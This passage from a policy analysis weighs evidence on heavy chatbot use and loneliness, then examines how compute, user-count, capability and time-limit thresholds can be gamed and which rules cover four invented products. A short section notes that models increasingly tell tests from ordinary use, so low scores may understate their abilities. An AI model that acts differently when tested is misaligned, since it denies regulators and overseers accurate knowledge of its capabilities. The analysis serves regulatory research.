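The randomised conditions had less clear effects. The March 2025 version of the paper reports that people in the voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than those in the text group, after adjusting for time spent chatting. But the voices also made people talk for longer, an average of 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice compared with 4.35 with text. Adjusting for time can therefore bias the comparison, because people who chat for ten minutes by text may differ from those who chat for ten minutes by voice. Another version of the abstract, published as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions.

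That null result is weak evidence about whether more time causes more harm. The engaging voice raised average use by 42% without making people detectably worse off. However, the increase was less than two minutes a day, and something else about the voice could have offset any harm from the extra time.

The trial had no group that avoided AI, so the slight average fall in loneliness over the month could be due to the season. Only 39% of the 2,539 people who signed up finished. If those who felt worse were more likely to leave, the trial would underestimate harm.

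### Distressed people may use chatbots more

Reverse causation is the main problem with studies that compare heavy and light users. Loneliness or depression may cause heavy chatbot use rather than result from it.

Depressed people's heavier use can alone create a large difference in depression rates between heavy and light users. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anyone's mood. It has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are depressed. Half of the depressed users talk to it for more than two hours a day, but only 5% of the other 900 do. The heavy users are 50 depressed people and 45 others, so 53% of them are depressed, compared with 5.5% of the light users. A survey would show depression to be almost ten times as common among heavy users.

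Phang and colleagues found some sign of this in their trial. People who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT more, though the correlation was only −0.09. Adjusting for starting scores removes part of the problem, but it doesn't account for events during the study. For example, someone whose partner leaves in the second week may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more because of the breakup.

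A survey taken at one point in time is even weaker evidence. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of users of the companion service Character.AI, found that using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being, especially when use was intense. The study cannot show whether the companionship use or the lower well-being came first.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not predict later connection, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis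 was exploratory.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after about a year. They found that intense use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being later, but that the two had small indirect links. Intense users tended to remain so, and people who used chatbots intensely at the second survey spent less time with others in person, which was associated with lower well-being.

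The researchers calculate the strength of an indirect link by multiplying its steps. A rise of one standard deviation in intensity went with a fall of 0.17 standard deviations in time spent with people, and a rise of one standard deviation in that time went with a rise of about 0.14 in well-being. Multiplying these gives roughly −0.02, a very small effect for an average user. Zhang and colleagues measured all three quantities at the same time, in the second survey, so people who already felt bad may have withdrawn from others and turned to the chatbot.

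Loneliness and heavy use could each cause the other. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes a possible vicious circle in which people with few contacts turn to a companion, see even less of others and become lonelier. A per-user trigger could still find people who needed help, but making them stop using the companion would address only part of the problem.

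### Experiments that change people's use

The best way to separate the two directions is to randomly assign how much people use a chatbot. Researchers could recruit people who already spend four hours a day with a virtual partner and assign each of them to a daily limit of 30 minutes, one hour or two hours, or to no limit. They could hardly ask other volunteers to start using one that much. They would compare the groups as assigned, including people who broke their limit, because those who obey a limit may be healthier to begin with. They would also have to add up each person's use across all chatbots.

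*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) comes closest to this design. In the trial, 306 people gave up AI for 14 days, while a comparison group of 319 gave it up for one day. The first group became less lonely and interacted more with other people. Prior loneliness can't easily explain the difference, because the researchers assigned the groups. But participants knew which group they were in and reported their own feelings, which may have exaggerated the effect. Some participants used AI mainly for work and may have asked a colleague for help instead. The trial compared usual use with almost none, so it can't show whether three hours is worse than one.

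Other experiments assign people to use a chatbot rather than to stop using one. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, describes a four-week experiment from the research network CESifo with more than 12,000 French adults. It found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier, even if they feel better about the conversation.

Smaller trials found no clear harm or benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships, though a trial of that size could easily miss a modest effect. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 new university students spent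 two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

Some studies also find benefits, mostly over short periods. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes five experiments by De Freitas and co-authors in which companion chatbots eased loneliness among people who already felt lonely. De Freitas recalls feeling better after only 15 minutes with one.

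A chatbot could comfort people in the moment and still do them no good over a month. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person got one of five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. People at first found the warmer versions much more engaging, but that advantage had shrunk by 62% by the twentieth session, while their sadness at ending conversations grew. The month of use had no discernible benefit for their mental or social health.

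Kirk and colleagues plot a dose-response curve in which the "dose" is the model's warmth, not hours of use. Attachment peaked with a moderately warm model and was lower with the warmest one. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person came to want the AI more while liking it less. At that rate, if 2,300 people used the warm version instead, about 100 more would develop this pattern. The pattern is a possible early sign of dependency, not a diagnosis of it.

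A separate group of 1,506 people talked to the AI only once. A month later, they were about half as likely to choose to say goodbye to it as those who had talked to it every weekday. This suggests that attachment builds over days and weeks, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or many. If so, a trigger that resets each session may miss someone who talks to a companion for 40 minutes every night for a year.

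### How many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis

Trials of this size say almost nothing about the worst outcomes, because these are rare. OpenAI has far more data. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October of that year, estimates how many users show signs of a crisis in a given week. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, cite OpenAI's figure of more than 800 million weekly users for the previous month, which gives these numbers:

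| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so the rows overlap and the total could be anywhere from 1.2 million to almost 3 million. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* also calculates 560,000 for the first row, but describes these users as people turning to ChatGPT for mental health help. OpenAI counted people with possible signs of an emergency, regardless of why they were using ChatGPT.

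OpenAI warns that it must accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. Suppose 400,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania in a week and its system detects 80% of them, or 320,000. If the system also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, about 240,000 people, it reaches the same total of 560,000, but more than four in ten of those flags are mistakes.

Even a perfect count of users with these signs would not measure how many people ChatGPT had harmed, and ChatGPT may have led some of them to get help. To estimate harm, researchers would need to know how often similar people who don't use chatbots show the same signs.

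The figures give one reason to count users. If every service had ChatGPT's rate, one with a million weekly users would have about 1,500 people a week with signs of suicidal planning, and one with 10,000 would have 15. But rates probably differ between services. A companion app that attracts lonely people might have ten times ChatGPT's rate, and would then reach 1,500 with only 100,000 weekly users.

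OpenAI did not break these estimates down by time spent, but it reported that 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened attachment. If the 0.15% of users with those signs sent an average number of messages, one in five of their messages would show them. If they sent ten times the average, one in 50 would. The published numbers fit both cases, though OpenAI could presumably check its own records to see which is closer.

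### How concentrated heavy use is

Most people in the MIT and OpenAI trial spent little more than the required five minutes a day. The average was 5.32 minutes, while the heaviest user averaged 27.65. Since the researchers paid people to take part and set a minimum, this spread is weak evidence about ordinary use.

Phang and colleagues also studied real ChatGPT accounts. They selected people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of its voice mode on at least one day, and used software to look for emotional cues in the conversations of about 6,000 of them. Most of these users almost never showed most of the cues. But the tenth of users who showed a given cue most often did so regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations.

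Emotional use was therefore very concentrated, even among heavy users. This does not mean that a few people account for most of the hours, and Phang and colleagues do not give each group's share of total time. In their survey, heavy voice users were only slightly more likely than randomly chosen ones to call ChatGPT a friend, so many people apparently talk to it a lot without becoming attached.

Emotional use is also uneven in the general population. When Kirk and colleagues surveyed their UK participants before the trial, 33% said they had used AI for company, conversation or comfort in the previous year, but only 4% did so daily.

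Average use can hide a small group of heavy users. In a hypothetical service with a million daily users, 90% spend five minutes a day, 9% spend half an hour and 1% spend three hours. The average is nine minutes, which seems low, but the top 1%, or 10,000 people, account for 20% of the total time. To identify this group, a regulator would need the distribution of use, such as the number of people above one, two and three hours a day, because neither the average nor the number of users would reveal it.

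### What happens during the hours

Even a full record of hours would not show what people and chatbots say to each other. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities about AI companions. They sorted the companions into ten roles and inferred signs of addiction from what people wrote. Chatbots in the role of romantic partner were often associated with using the chatbot to change one's mood (38%) and with strong attachment (15%). Disruption to daily life came up more with the more practical-sounding roles of coach (25%) and guardian (19%). If this pattern holds more widely, a law that covers only romantic or friendly companions would miss some of this disruption.

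But people choose whether to post on Reddit, and those with a dramatic story have more reason to do so. About 62% of the posts came from a single community, for users of Replika, and the researchers took only popular posts from the Character.AI community. The posts can reveal kinds of harm that nobody had thought to study, but not how common they are, because nobody knows how many users had nothing to report. They also cannot provide a dose-response curve, because there is no consistent record of how long each person used the chatbot. Agarwal and colleagues extracted slightly more benefits (11,245) than harms (10,852), but this does not mean that companions do more good than harm, because the posts are not a representative sample of users' experiences.

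Chatbots also differ in how they respond to the same person. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations in which software played someone who was thinking about or planning suicide. Another AI model counted harmful behaviours, such as validating harmful beliefs or discouraging contact with other people. Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general-purpose chatbots, which ranged from 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 12.0 for Grok 4.3.

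Every conversation had 20 turns, so all of them would count the same under a measure of use. The test involved no real people and covered only severe crises, so it can't show that an ordinary hour on Replika is three times as harmful as an hour on a general-purpose chatbot. The result is still a good reason to doubt that one time limit suits every product.

### The evidence for a two- or three-hour limit

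None of these studies supports a cut-off of two or three hours. In most of the trials that lasted several weeks, people were asked to use a chatbot for five to ten minutes a day. Three hours is more than six times the daily average of the heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial, so applying its results to a three-hour session would be guesswork. Zhang and colleagues followed people for much longer, but instead of hours they measured how far chatbots had become part of a person's everyday life.

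Some evidence counts against any sharp cut-off. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Folk and Dunn found that even small increases in chatbot use mattered. If so, a three-hour reminder comes too late for many people. A legislator could still defend it as a precaution that interrupts few users, but the evidence doesn't support three hours any more than one. A strict limit is harder to defend this way because it also takes the chatbot away from people who benefit from it.

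To find a cut-off, researchers would have to compare people across the range the laws cover, from half an hour to four hours or more, and see whether outcomes suddenly get worse at some point. A randomised trial could do this for loneliness or sleep, but not for psychosis, because cases are too rare. At OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.07%, a trial of 981 people would average 0.7 cases a week.

For rare harms, a case-control study would be more practical. Researchers would compare people admitted to hospital with psychosis to similar chatbot users who stayed well, measuring how much each group had used chatbots in the months before. They should exclude the last weeks before admission, when the illness may have driven up use. With the patients' consent, hospitals would have to share diagnoses and chatbot companies would have to share hours of use, which the Danish records study lacked.

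## How each threshold can be gamed

A company or user games a threshold by getting below it without reducing the risk. A time limit on chatbot use, for example, would do little for a teenager who could get round it by opening a second app, even if researchers found the number of hours at which use becomes harmful. Other thresholds have similar weaknesses. How much this matters depends on what the company or user would have to change, how difficult or expensive the change would be, and whether anyone would notice.

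Companies often stay below a threshold through ordinary business decisions. Developers use distillation to make models cheaper to run, and this lowers training compute whether or not they intend to avoid the AI Act's obligations. Intent matters for penalties, since it would be unfair to fine a company for good engineering, but the risk is the same either way because the model has the same capabilities. A rule that punishes only deliberate avoidance would therefore leave much of the problem in place, and changing what the law counts usually works better.

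### Deciding that the law does not apply

A company can easily avoid a law if it gets to decide whether the law covers it. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, regulates employers that use automated tools to choose among job applicants. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that these employers must pay for a yearly independent audit for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, publish a summary and notify applicants. The law has no numerical threshold and instead applies when an employer's software meets a definition. Employers have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether it does, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024).

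Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% had posted an audit. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every public audit report and had found only 44 by early November 2024, sixteen months after the law took effect.

These numbers don't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because some may not have used such a tool and others may have used one but decided that the definition excluded it. Both groups look the same as employers that ignored the law.

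New York City did little to check whether companies were complying with Local Law 144. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the city department responsible for enforcing the law found one problem among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department has since promised more active enforcement.

A law can reduce this problem by requiring companies to report their figure even if it is below the threshold, so that failing to report is a violation. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does this for user numbers. The AI Act doesn't do this for training compute. A provider that estimates its training compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, has no general duty to notify the Commission.

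### What compute definitions leave out

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that make a model more capable without adding as much to its official training compute. It compares the AI Act with President Biden's revoked executive order and California's vetoed SB 1047. It describes what developers could do, but gives no example of a developer doing so to avoid a law.

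| Technique | Effect | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Improves a model whose original training was below the threshold | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Reuse of earlier models | Cuts training compute by up to about 10 times | Cover the new model if its parent is above the threshold, or lower the threshold to a tenth |
| Model expansion | Cuts training compute by 20% to 76% | Lower the threshold to a half or a fifth |
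| More computation at the time of use | 100 to 1,000 times more per request can replace about 100 times more training | Convert the extra into training compute and add it |

A developer could avoid a compute threshold by training a model to just below it, then continuing to train it on general data and calling that fine-tuning. Biden's order did not specify whether the second stage counted. SB 1047 would have counted it only if the original model was already above the threshold. The EU and California's SB 53 both count fine-tuning, so this loophole has mostly closed.

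Pistillo and Villalobos would not count all of it. Fine-tuning usually takes little compute, and it is everywhere. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They therefore look for the smallest amount that reliably makes a model better. A model's loss varies by about 1% by chance, so they require a fall of 2%. In the scaling law they use, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, which gives:

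(compute after / compute before)^(−0.15) = 0.98

compute after / compute before = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, rounded up to 15%. Separate rounds of fine-tuning count together toward the threshold, so a developer can't stay under it by fine-tuning a little at a time.

But the 15% rule creates a new threshold to stay below. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 1.2 × 10^25 on fine-tuning. The total is 1.02 × 10^26, above California's threshold, but the fine-tuning is only 13% of the pre-training compute, so it would not count. Adding up all the compute, as California does, seems better for a developer's own models.

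A relative limit is more useful when one company modifies another's model. In that case, the Commission's limit is a third of the original compute. By the formula above, a company could add 30% more compute, lower the loss by about 4% and still not become the provider of a new model. Pistillo and Villalobos also mention a fine-tuning method that can greatly improve performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute, too little to trigger a 15% rule.

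### Hidden parents and longer thinking

Reuse is the harder gap to close. It includes distillation and a related technique called kickstarting, in which a new agent learns a task from trained agents and may surpass them. A developer could train a parent model far above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the smaller model that learned from it. Pistillo and Villalobos call the parent an "incognito" model and note that this strategy depends on whether regulators check models used only internally.

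The proposal to cover any model whose parent is above the threshold deals with this directly. But it would also cover a weak model that learned very little from a strong parent, and a developer that trains on another company's outputs may not know how much compute went into training the parent.

Their alternative, lowering the threshold to a tenth, rests on weaker evidence. Several of their examples compare model sizes, not training compute, and a smaller model isn't necessarily as good as its parent. The savings also vary too widely for a single correction to fit. In one set of experiments the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5, while in another case the saving was a factor of 50. A lower threshold would also reach some very small developers, since a team of six built Orca, one of the distilled models they cite.

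Model expansion adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger one. The EU probably counts the compute from both stages already, so the technique's only remaining advantage is that training takes less compute. It seems arbitrary to lower the threshold for this technique but not for better data or a better design that saves as much compute. A law that corrected for every such improvement would be using effective compute as its metric, which Heim and Koessler rejected as too hard to measure. Bommasani and colleagues say policymakers should be able to replace a metric as well as update its value, and that may be more realistic if these techniques keep spreading.

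A developer can stay under a training-compute threshold by having the model use more computation when it answers, but this becomes less worthwhile as use grows because the extra computation recurs with every token. In Pistillo and Villalobos's calculations, a model trained with 10^24 operations normally needs about 10^11 operations per token. If it uses 10^14 instead, they would treat it as if it had been trained with 100 times more compute, or 10^26 operations. The developer avoids nearly 10^26 training operations but adds about 10^14 operations to every token. The added operations cancel out the saving after 10^12 tokens, or a billion answers of 1,000 tokens each, which a chatbot giving 100 million answers a day would produce in ten days.

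The extra cost is small for someone who needs only a few thousand answers. The technique is therefore a poor way to keep a popular product below the threshold, but it works quite well for getting dangerous help from a model that the threshold missed. The proposed remedy is also hard to apply, because a user may decide how long a model works on a problem. For maths and coding, enough extra computation during answering can substitute for 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training, so a regulator would have to watch models trained with as little as 10^22 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that there are hundreds of models above 10^23 and even more above 10^22.

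A developer doesn't have to hide compute that the law doesn't count. Lying about compute is riskier, because a regulator can check the reported total against chip records and the model's size.

### Weak test results

Developers may test their models less thoroughly than they could, and models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use. A regulator can repeat a test, but it is often hard to tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the ability or that the test failed to bring it out.

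The risk of gaming is smaller when a threshold measures general ability than when it measures dangerous skills. Companies advertise high scores in maths and coding to win customers, so a company that gave the regulator much lower scores would contradict its own marketing. It could stay below a general capability threshold honestly only by selling a worse product than its competitors. Companies don't advertise how well their models can help someone make a biological weapon, so a low score on that skill wouldn't reduce sales, and the regulator would have no public figure to compare it with.

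### Splitting, anonymous access and resale

A company can't easily reduce its number of users to get below a threshold, but it can split them among several products. Suppose a companion app has 1.6 million users, and the law applies to any chatbot with more than one million. The company could replace the app with four, each built around one character and each with 400,000 users, and the law would no longer cover any of them. It would have to pay to maintain and promote four products, and anyone who looked up who owned them would notice. A law can prevent this by counting users across all of a company's chatbots, as California's SB 1119 does with the hours a child spends on them.

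A company could also dip below the threshold for a month and stop reporting. Röttger and colleagues suggest that once a company has to report its user numbers, it should continue until it can show that it no longer meets the threshold.

The AI Act's criteria for systemic risk refer to registered business users and registered end-users. If a company lets people use its chatbot without an account, the registered total can fall while actual use rises. This is easy for a chatbot that people use like a search engine, but much harder for a companion app, which can't easily keep each user's history or sell subscriptions without accounts. China's rules for human-like AI services handle this well by setting one threshold for registered users and another for active ones.

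Resale through an API spreads users across companies. If a developer sells its model to 20 apps with 900,000 users each, the model reaches up to 18 million people although no app has a million. Developers sell API access because it makes money, so this would happen even without a threshold. Whether this is a loophole depends on the harm the law addresses. The law should add up the apps' users if the concern is a political slant in the model, as Röttger and colleagues propose for companies with enough users to have to report. If the concern is emotional dependence, the apps may differ so much in design that it makes sense to judge each separately.

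### Telegram and the threshold of 45 million

By its own count, Telegram, a messaging app with large public channels, has stayed below the DSA's threshold of 45 million monthly EU users for very large platforms. In February 2024 it reported 41 million. When its next update was due in August, it said only that it had "significantly fewer than 45 million". Akkoc (2024) reported in *Telegram could face greater EU scrutiny* that the Commission had doubts about the claim and wanted a precise figure, which the DSA requires. The Commission's research service began work on its own estimate.

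Outside data didn't settle whether Telegram was over the threshold. Bloomberg's *EU builds case to place Telegram under stricter content scrutiny* (2024) cited an estimate from the traffic-analysis firm Similarweb that Telegram had 50.7 million monthly Android users in seven of the EU's 27 countries. That figure is above the threshold even without iPhone users or the other twenty countries. But private messaging doesn't count under the DSA, and Similarweb can't distinguish people who read public channels from people who only message their friends. A Commission spokesperson said it was up to Telegram to separate the two groups, and that the Commission could count everyone if necessary.

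It had not done so by July 2026, when Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón argued for designating Telegram in *What a Growing Telegram Disinformation Network Reveals About the DSA* (2026). They point out that Telegram has given no exact figure for EU users since February 2024, although its worldwide total has passed one billion. Akkoc put that total at just over 900 million in August 2024. If the EU figure of 41 million had grown at the same rate, it would now be about 45.6 million. This is only a rough estimate, since Telegram may be growing faster elsewhere. Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón also note that the Commission has designated WhatsApp's Channels feature, which they consider the closest equivalent.

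The most recent statement on Telegram's website, *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act*, again gives no user count for February 2026 and says that only "non-essential elements" of the service may count as a platform. This could be true. The chat service Discord also gives no number, saying only that its total is "well below 45 million" (Discord, 2026). Nobody outside Telegram can show that its count is wrong, but a company comfortably below a threshold has little reason to withhold the number.

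The rules make such a case hard to resolve. The Commission could issue a binding method for counting users but has so far relied on non-binding guidance. Under that guidance, anyone who sees a platform's content counts as an active user. People can read public Telegram channels without subscribing, so Telegram's count could depend heavily on whether it includes them. Responsibility is also divided, because the Commission supervises a platform under the strictest rules only after designating it. While Telegram says it is below the threshold, a national regulator is responsible for enforcing its duty to give an exact figure. The European Commission's *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen* (2025), a reply to a parliamentary question, names the Belgian regulator as Telegram's supervisor because the company's legal representative is in Belgium. That regulator was not yet fully operational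 when the dispute began.

Some companies do report figures just above the threshold. Roblox, a gaming platform, declared 46.6 million EU users (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*), and the Commission designated it. A single company just above or below the threshold is weak evidence of whether companies are avoiding it. Bunching, an unusual number of companies just below a threshold, would be better evidence. For example, it would be suspicious if twelve platforms reported between 43 and 45 million users and only three reported between 45 and 47 million. Nobody can check for bunching when companies near the threshold don't publish exact numbers.

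### Getting round a time limit

Most evasion of a per-user trigger comes from the user. Users have little reason to avoid a three-hour reminder, because they can close it and carry on. A limit that stops the conversation gives them more reason. A child can try to start a new session, open a second account with an adult's date of birth, or switch to another company's app, each of which takes a few minutes at most. The main drawback is losing a companion that remembers earlier conversations, so a child attached to one character may prefer a second account to a new app.

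The company has little reason to prevent this if it earns money from use, and recognising the same child across accounts or apps would require more personal data.

In November 2019, China began requiring online game companies to limit under-18s to an hour and a half of play a day, or three hours on public holidays, and to block them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) compared the 11 weeks before the rules with the 11 weeks after, using records from Unity, a company whose software many game developers use. The data covered 7.04 billion hours of play, more than a million games and about 2.4 billion player profiles. That is more profiles than China has people, so many players must have had several.

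They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week. In an average week, 0.77% of profiles played heavily before the rules and 0.88% afterwards. The odds of heavy play therefore rose by a factor of:

(0.88 / 99.12) / (0.77 / 99.23) ≈ 1.14

The researchers decided before the analysis to treat only a doubling as important, so they count this as no meaningful change. Heavy play rose by more than that in several countries without the new rules, including Belgium, Poland and Sweden. Average playing time in China also rose slightly, from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. In September 2021 China cut the limit to one hour on Fridays, weekends and holidays, and again heavy play did not fall.

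Zendle and colleagues suggest that children may have borrowed adults' accounts, hidden their location with a VPN, or moved from big companies' games to small ones that ignored the rules. They found no sign of a rush to open new accounts, since new installations fell after November 2019. A sample of 10,000 regular players that could include VPN users showed no fall in heavy play either.

Because the data did not include players' ages, the study can't show which of these happened, or whether the rules failed at all among children. Tencent reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If they also made up 6.4% of the heavy players in the Unity data, and the rules stopped every one of them, heavy play would have fallen from 0.77% to about 0.72%. A rise among adults as small as the one in the data could have hidden that drop. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge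 that adults could mask an effect on children, but think an ineffective policy is the most plausible explanation. The data are consistent with that explanation but give little reason to prefer it.

The records also come mostly from small developers' games. If children left Tencent's games for these, their total play could have fallen even while play in the Unity data rose. The study suggests that a limit on big chatbot companies may send some users to small ones. It is also a reason to require chatbot companies to share usage data by age group, so that researchers can tell whether a limit works.

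### Which thresholds are hardest to avoid

No study compares the four kinds of threshold directly, so any ranking is a matter of judgement. User counts are probably the most expensive to avoid, because a service far above the threshold would have to give up customers or break itself apart. False compute figures are the easiest to detect, although that doesn't help with techniques that the law leaves out. Time limits are the least expensive to avoid, and gaming them is the hardest to detect. In the table, 1 means the highest cost or the best chance of detection.

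| Threshold | Cost of avoidance | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| User counts | 1: splitting a service or giving up accounts costs money and customers, though a vague statement is cheap for a company near the threshold | 2: outsiders can see that a service is large, but only the company can separate the users who count |
| Capability evaluations | 2: a truly weaker model loses sales, but weak testing for dangerous skills costs little | 3: a regulator can repeat the tests, but a low score may not reveal everything a model can do |
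| Training compute | 3: distillation and similar techniques often save the developer money | 1: a regulator can check reported totals against chip records and model size, though an unreleased parent model is harder to find |
| Intensity of use | 4: a user needs only a new session, a second account or another app | 4: no company sees a person's use of its competitors' apps, and linking accounts requires more personal data |

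## What each rule catches, alone and in combination

Even if no company tries to avoid a threshold, it can miss a product that does harm or cover one that does none. Four invented products show where this happens:

- A lab model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Its developer uses it only inside its own laboratory.
- A general chatbot that runs on the same model after its release and has 200 million monthly users.
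- A large companion app with three million monthly users. It runs on an open model that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train.
- A small companion app on the same open model. Its 60,000 monthly users spend an average of two hours a day on it.

The results depend on several assumptions. The laboratory has annual revenue above $500 million and no plans yet to release the lab model in the EU. Two start-ups own the companion apps, and neither has changed the open model much. For each rule, all of a product's users live where the rule applies. The small app has fewer than a million registered accounts. The one-million-user threshold omits the extra conditions in the Utah and Nebraska bills, and the three-hour reminder applies to users of any age on any chatbot open to the public.

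| Rule | Lab model | General chatbot | Large companion app | Small companion app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption at 10^25 FLOP | Probably not covered yet | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| California SB 53 | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU criterion of 10,000 business users | Not met | Almost certainly met | Not met through the app | Not met through the app |
| One million monthly users | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
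| China's 100,000 monthly users | Not covered | Covered only if it offers continuing emotional interaction | Covered | Below the threshold, but assessed at launch |
| SB 243's definition | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
| Three-hour reminder | Does not apply | Only users with long sessions | Only users with long sessions | Only users with long sessions |

### Misses and needless catches

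The lab model was trained with 50 times the EU threshold's compute, but the AI Act's duties fall on companies that put a model on the market. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not outsiders can use it. The lab must plan for the risk that the model gets around human oversight, and must normally send the state a summary of its internal risk assessments every three months.

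The other rules miss the lab model because they depend on outside users. SB 243, reproduced in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), also excludes bots used only for internal research. Missing the lab model is a serious gap only for laws about catastrophic risk, since people outside the laboratory can't talk to the model and so can't become attached to it. SB 53 has a gap here too, because theft of the lab model would count as a reportable incident only if it led to death or injury. Utah's failed bill would have required a large developer to report any theft of a frontier model's weights.

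Almost every rule covers the general chatbot, though not always usefully. If one user in 20,000 is a registered EU business, the model meets the criterion of 10,000 business users, but this adds nothing because its training compute has already put it in the systemic-risk class. SB 53 covers the chatbot's developer only for catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It would not cover harm to a thousand lonely users one at a time. The three-hour reminder would also go to a programmer who had spent the afternoon fixing code, which is unnecessary but does little harm.

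According to City-Yuwa's translation, China's rules exclude work assistants and question-answering services only if they don't involve continuing emotional interaction. The general chatbot's user count of 200 million therefore doesn't determine whether the rules cover it. If its developer added a virtual friend, the developer would have to assess that feature before launch.

Both compute thresholds miss the large companion app, whose model used 60% of the EU threshold and 6% of California's. This is reasonable for weapons and cyberattacks, unless the model is distilled and unusually capable for its compute. For emotional harm, the compute figure is irrelevant. The business-user criterion also misses the app, because its owner counts as only one business user of the open model. Even if 10,000 other companies registered to use that model, any extra duties would fall on the model's provider,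 not the app. The one-million-user threshold catches the app, but it would also catch a recipe chatbot with three million users.

All the thresholds based on compute or user numbers miss the small companion app. Its 60,000 users spend two hours a day each on it, or 120,000 hours in total. The large app matches that total if its users average 2.4 minutes a day, so the small app may well account for less use overall. The concern is how much time each person spends, and how serious that is depends on the dose-response relation, which is unsettled.

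An average of two hours doesn't show how many of the small app's users would get the three-hour reminder. If everyone used the app for exactly two hours, nobody would get the reminder. At most 40,000 people could use the app for three hours on an average day, because that would account for all 120,000 hours, and they would get the reminder only if they did so in one session. China's final rules require a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, so they would reach some people whom a three-hour rule misses.

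SB 243 catches both companion apps because its definition doesn't depend on size. It may also catch other products, and Crowell & Moring gives the example of a hotel's friendly virtual concierge that remembers returning guests.

### "And" rules, "or" rules and sequences

Legislators can combine conditions to correct some of these errors. Adding a condition narrows a rule if products must meet all the conditions, and widens it if meeting any one is enough. A rule for products with 10^26 operations and a million users would cover only the general chatbot. With "or" instead of "and", it would cover everything except the small companion app.

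Suppose a rule has three conditions, each of which misses 10% of dangerous products and wrongly catches 10% of harmless ones. If the errors are independent, an "and" rule misses:

1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 27% of dangerous products

If three tests each misclassify 10% of products, and their errors are independent, an "and" rule that requires a product to meet all three wrongly catches 0.1% of harmless products (0.1^3) and misses 27% of dangerous ones. An "or" rule that requires a product to meet any one of them misses 0.1% of dangerous products and catches 27% of harmless ones. In practice, the tests' errors often overlap, which makes the difference between the two rules smaller.

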